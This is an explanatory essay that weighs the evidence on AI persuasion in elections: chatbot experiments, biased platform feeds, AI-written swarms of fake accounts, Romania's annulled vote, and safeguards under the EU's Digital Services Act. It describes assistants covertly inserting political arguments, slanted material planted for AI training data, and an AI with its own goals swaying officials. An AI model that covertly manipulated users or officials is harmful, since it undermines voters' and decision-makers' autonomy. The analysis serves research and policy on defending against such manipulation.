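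Few people seem to start conversations about elections with chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, about five weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote. Politics, public policy and social issues together came up in about 6%. On the researchers' own platform, about 0.7% of conversations concerned the midterms, even though participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week.

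Their participants were also unusual. The researchers emailed almost five million voters, and fewer than one in a thousand enrolled. Those in the experiment were more likely than other registered voters to be Democrats and to have voted in recent elections.

The effect of persuasion on national opinion depends heavily on how many people it reaches. Suppose 5% of voters have one open conversation with a chatbot, every chatbot argues for the same side, and each conversation has the 21-point effect found for UBI. National opinion would move by about 1 point. If only 15% of the effect lasted until election day, as in the 2026 follow-up, the shift would be less than 0.2 points. A feed that moved half of all voters by 1 point would shift national opinion by 0.5 points, which is more than the lasting effect of the chatbots.

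Even this calculation assumes that nobody argues back. Participants in the experiments by Hackenburg, Lin and Velez heard from a persuader on only one side, but in a real campaign both sides could use chatbots. Opposing arguments might cancel out, or the side with the more persuasive model might win. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

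## Which fears about AI persuasion at scale does the evidence support?

A persuasive message changes an election only if it reaches many people, they pay attention, and the effect lasts until they vote. Opponents can also respond to it. The best-supported fear is that a platform's owner could change its feed to favor one side, because the owner already has the audience.

### From one mind to an election result

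A rough formula puts these steps together:

change in the vote = people reached × attention × effect per person × persistence − what opponents win back

Suppose a fifth of voters use a platform, and its feed raises support for a policy by an average of 5 percentage points across all users, including those who pay it little attention. Suppose also that only a tenth of that increase affects votes, because some of it fades before election day and many people vote on other grounds. The feed then shifts the vote by 0.2 × 5 × 0.1 = 0.1 percentage points. That changes the outcome of a two-candidate race only if the candidate who would otherwise have won had less than 50.1% of the vote. If opponents win back half of that shift, it falls to 0.05 points.

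Doubling any of the three numbers doubles the answer, so most of the uncertainty in the answer comes from the number we know least about. The table changes one number at a time.

| Input | Starting value | Low value | Result moves by | High value | Result moves by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters reached | 20% | 1% | 0.005 points | 50% | 0.25 points |
| Shift on the issue | 5 points | 1 point | 0.02 points | 21 points | 0.42 points |
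| Share that carries into votes | 10% | 1% | 0.01 points | 60% | 0.6 points |

The low value for reach comes from Chen and colleagues, who placed ads on Meta's platforms offering people $1 to talk to a political chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. The shifts of 1 and 21 points come from the hidden and open arguments about universal basic income (UBI), respectively.

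No good estimate exists for the last row, so its range comes from a related question. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video ad's effect in a survey experiment would remain in real life. The median answer was 14%, but individual answers ranged from 1% to 60%.

Most experiments measure the effect per person, and we know it much more precisely than how many people a persuader can reach or how much of the effect carries over to votes.

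Chen and colleagues did a similar calculation for chatbots. They estimated that showing their ad to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes, or one vote for every 2,300 people who saw it. They put the cost at $48 to $74 per vote, compared with $100 for video ads. But they assumed that video ads would keep only 1% of their effect outside the survey, while chatbots would keep all of it. If video ads kept 14%, the experts' median, each vote they won would cost about $7. The chatbots in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones are probably more persuasive, but that doesn't make people more willing to start a conversation.

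### Could an owner quietly tilt a feed?

The owner of a large platform, or a government with power over the owner, could favour one side by changing the ranking formula or retraining the model behind it. Users come back every day, so the effect doesn't have to last for months without repeated exposure.

The closest evidence is the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, in which X's ranked feed moved opinions on current issues by the equivalent of about 6 points on an evenly split question. If half of voters used the platform and a tenth of that shift carried into their votes, the feed would move an election by 0.3 points. An owner who deliberately used the feed to persuade might achieve more.

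The main reason to doubt that a platform's owner could sway voters is that the Facebook experiments found no change in political attitudes. An owner could probably have more influence by pushing an issue for months before a campaign, or in a contest between little-known candidates.

If a platform's owner secretly tilted its algorithm toward one party, audits would probably detect a strong tilt, since they have already found political leans on Twitter and TikTok. But the owner might still be able to hide the cause, because a lean can also arise from what users post and like. A sudden jump in one party's reach, with no matching change in users' behaviour, would be much harder to explain innocently. It would be especially worrying shortly before an election, or on a platform that had just shut researchers out.

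### Could outsiders flood feeds with AI-written posts?

Outsiders who can't change a platform's ranking can still open accounts on it. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) warns about groups of AI agents that keep the same identities over time, pursue a shared goal while varying their wording, and adapt to how people respond, with little human supervision. Such swarms would be harder to detect than older networks of false accounts, which tended to repeat themselves and which platforms caught by looking for suspiciously similar behaviour.

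The argument is mainly about false consensus. People judge an idea partly by how many others seem to hold it, and they give more weight to voices that seem independent. Suppose 100 people discuss a proposal and 30 of them support it. If 70 false accounts join on their side, readers see 100 supporters out of 170, and a minority view looks like the majority's even if none of the false accounts makes a good argument.

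In the best evidence on an earlier operation, the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout and found that 1% of users saw 70% of the campaign's content. Schroeder and colleagues reply that the campaign aimed to spread distrust as well as influence votes, and that relying on human workers limited how fast it could write and adapt.

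AI does remove that limit, but a campaign can write a hundred times as much and still reach only the same 1% of users. Schroeder and colleagues think swarms could get around this by finding receptive communities and winning followers there, depending on how platforms and governments respond. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which looks at Mali and Ethiopia, calls the full capabilities "emerging rather than entrenched" and suggests that gaps in language data may hold back fully autonomous operations.

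This threat would look more serious if researchers found that false accounts were reaching many undecided people, or if an experiment showed that people who see a swarm's posts misjudge what their neighbours think and change their own views to match.

### What does Romania's annulled election show?

Romania's top court annulled the 2024 presidential election after Călin Georgescu, an outsider, won the first round, according to The Rio Times' *Why Romania's Court Cancelled a Presidential Election* (2026). Romanian authorities had reported massive disinformation campaigns and the use of bots on TikTok. The European Commission opened an inquiry into whether TikTok had met its legal duties and was still asking the company for evidence in October 2026, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026).

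Nobody has measured how many votes the online campaign changed. To do that, researchers would need to know how many voters saw the posts because of false accounts, how many would have seen Georgescu's videos anyway, and how those people would otherwise have voted. His win after the campaign doesn't show that the campaign caused it. The case is good evidence that governments take the threat seriously, though it is weak evidence of how persuasive the posts were.

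Whatever the answer, Romanians lost an election result, and they still disagree about who was manipulating whom. Mediafax's *AUR acuză Comisia Europeană de implicare în cenzurarea mesajelor electorale din România* (2026) reports that the nationalist party AUR accuses the Commission and Romania's telecoms regulator of censoring campaign messages. AUR has a political interest in saying so, but voters can't check either account without the evidence. Nathalie Loiseau, who chairs the European Parliament's special committee on protecting democracy, has urged the Commission to publish its findings on the platforms, according to Digi24's *Bruxelles-ul, îndemnat să publice ancheta privind anularea alegerilor* (2026).

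### Could a popular assistant lean one way?

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues use the episode to show that whoever controls an assistant's instructions or training can try to steer millions of users. People noticed Grok's remarks at once because they were so out of place, so a subtler attempt is more worrying because it could go undetected.

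Velez and colleagues tested an AI assistant that worked hidden arguments about universal basic income (UBI) into its conversations. Over eight weeks, the arguments moved a hypothetical vote on UBI by about 1 point. If half of voters used such an assistant and a tenth of the shift carried over into actual votes, an election result would move by 0.05 points, or about 0.2 points at the top of the study's margin of error. The assistant found a chance to mention UBI in only 3.4% of conversations, and the effect showed no sign of growing across seven weekly surveys.

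A company could try harder to persuade people, but Velez and colleagues argue that it would then lose users. Their evidence is mixed. People who got the hidden arguments were 0.11 standard deviations less willing to recommend the assistant or keep using it, but they trusted it as much as the control group did and sent about as many messages. The message counts are weak evidence, since the researchers were paying people to use the assistant.

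The experiment may also understate what a determined company could do. The researchers changed only the assistant's instructions, and further training can make a model more persuasive. A general lean to the left or right would also be relevant in far more conversations than UBI was, though auditors would have more evidence to find.

Outsiders might also bias an assistant by planting slanted material in its sources. Schroeder and colleagues describe a pro-Kremlin network called "Pravda" that duplicates articles across hundreds of websites with few human readers, apparently so that AI companies' software will collect them as training data. The researchers don't show how much this has changed any model's answers.

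The main protection for now is that few people ask chatbots how to vote. That protection would weaken if many more people did, or if one assistant answered most of a country's questions about the news.

### What about persuading a few powerful people?

A lobbying group, or an AI system with goals of its own, might try to persuade a minister, a judge or a company board instead of the public. It would need regular private contact with them, for example through an AI assistant that drafts their briefings. Reaching many people would hardly matter, because changing one person's mind can be enough.

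Suppose a committee is about to vote 5 to 4, and an AI adviser tries to change the mind of each of the five members in the majority. If each has a 20% chance of switching, close to the 21-point shift in the open conversation about UBI, the chance that at least one switches is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If each has only a 2% chance, the chance that at least one switches is about 10%.

Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. The experiments on AI persuasion recruited ordinary people, often to discuss subjects on which they had no firm views. Officials usually know more about the decisions they are making. They have colleagues and staff who will argue back, and they may have to defend their decisions in public. These differences should make them harder to persuade than the participants in the experiments.

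On the other hand, AI did better than elite debaters in long conversations full of facts, and an official who already works with an assistant doesn't need an advertisement to start talking to it. The weak results for hidden persuasion of the public are therefore little reassurance about officials. Experiments in which AI changed professionals' decisions in their own field would be a strong reason for concern, as would a government office that relied on a single system for its briefings.

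### Harms that don't require changing anyone's mind

The same tools can do harm even if nobody adopts a new opinion. A feed can change which issues people think about. X's feed, for example, raised the priority users gave to Republican issues by 4.7 points. A feed can also stir up people who already hold a view, as anti-refugee posts on Facebook may have done in Germany.

Swaying an election can also mean discouraging people from voting. When a supporter stays at home, the candidate's margin shrinks by half as much as when one switches sides, but confusion or disgust may be enough to keep someone at home. Schroeder and colleagues warn that AI swarms could target such messages at particular groups. There is little evidence on this so far. In a 2020 experiment, leaving Facebook did not detectably change turnout, but the experiment did not test a campaign designed to suppress it.

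Harassment can do harm while reaching even fewer people. If thousands of fake accounts abuse one journalist or candidate, that person may leave public life before anyone discovers that the accounts are fake. An average over millions of users would show no effect, even though the public had lost a critic or a candidate.

Another fear is that AI persuasion could erode trust. Schroeder and colleagues point out that some manipulators may be happy to get caught, because news of the operation makes people doubt everything else they read. Users may also start accusing real opponents of being bots. Exaggerated warnings about AI persuasion could do some of the same harm. But distrust could also have a good effect if it leads people from their feeds to news outlets that take responsibility for their mistakes.

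Most of these harms are less well measured than persuasion. The small effects in persuasion experiments don't rule them out.

### Which safeguards follow from which threat?

Outsiders can detect a biased feed only if they can see what the platform shows people and how that changes over time. The strongest legal tool for this is the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which sets extra rules for services that reach at least a tenth of the EU's population each month. According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, these services must assess risks to elections, pay for independent audits, offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, give researchers data and explain their algorithms to regulators. The European Commission can fine violators up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

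Much of this is just beginning. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that child safety dominates this year's risk reports and audits, and that the documents don't address whether companies are keeping users safe. Such an audit is very different from one that measures which party's posts a feed promotes.

Giving researchers access to platform data could fill that gap. Approved researchers can ask for non-public data such as personal recommendation histories and internal documents, according to a policy paper from the Weizenbaum Institute. They would need this material to tell a deliberate tilt from an accidental one. But DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) reports that one team applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened, and learned the following February that it had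 failed five of the seven criteria. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, the process is "at a very early stage" and Ireland's regulator will probably begin ordering platforms to release data soon.

Researchers have meanwhile lost access to older sources of data. X ended free data access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed its transparency tool CrowdTangle in 2024, according to *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026).

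Platforms could also disclose ranking changes with little effort. Meta, for example, still keeps the dates of most of its 2020 emergency changes secret. With a dated public record of major changes, researchers could check whether a party's reach jumped when the ranking formula changed.

Giving users a choice of feed may help less than it seems. The European Data Protection Board says in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) that platforms should present the options equally and not nudge people towards the one based on profiling. But people on X who switched the algorithm off kept the opinions they had, so the choice may help new users more than long-standing ones.

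Swarms require different measures. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to look for coordinated false accounts instead of judging whether posts are true, and to stop counting fake engagement when they rank posts or pay creators. They also propose an international network of researchers to publish verified reports of incidents. These are mostly proposals, and they carry risks. Detectors can mistake a real protest movement for a swarm, identity checks can endanger dissidents, and a government could use the rules to punish platforms it dislikes. AUR's complaint shows how quickly people can suspect a government of doing this, whether or not the suspicion is justified.

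More progress has been made on labelling AI content, but labels probably have less effect, since they made no difference to persuasion in the experiment Hedrih described. Scott and Jahangir report that TikTok labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, though it is unclear what share of all its AI videos that was.

An assistant that leans one way is easier to test from outside because anyone can ask it questions. Velez and colleagues suggest that auditors repeat the same prompts and watch for answers that become more political. In August 2026 the Commission brought ChatGPT under the DSA's strictest rules. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) notes that the Commission had to classify ChatGPT as a search engine because the law has no category for large AI platforms. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI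 political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports that users can also learn to resist, even from a brief lesson.

None of this does much to protect a minister who consults an AI assistant in private. Public audits can't cover those conversations, and an assistant that serves a few hundred officials falls far below the DSA's threshold of 45 million users. Sensible precautions would be closer to lobbying rules. Offices could keep records of the advice they get from AI, disclose when it shaped a decision, and have someone who doesn't use the same system argue the other side.
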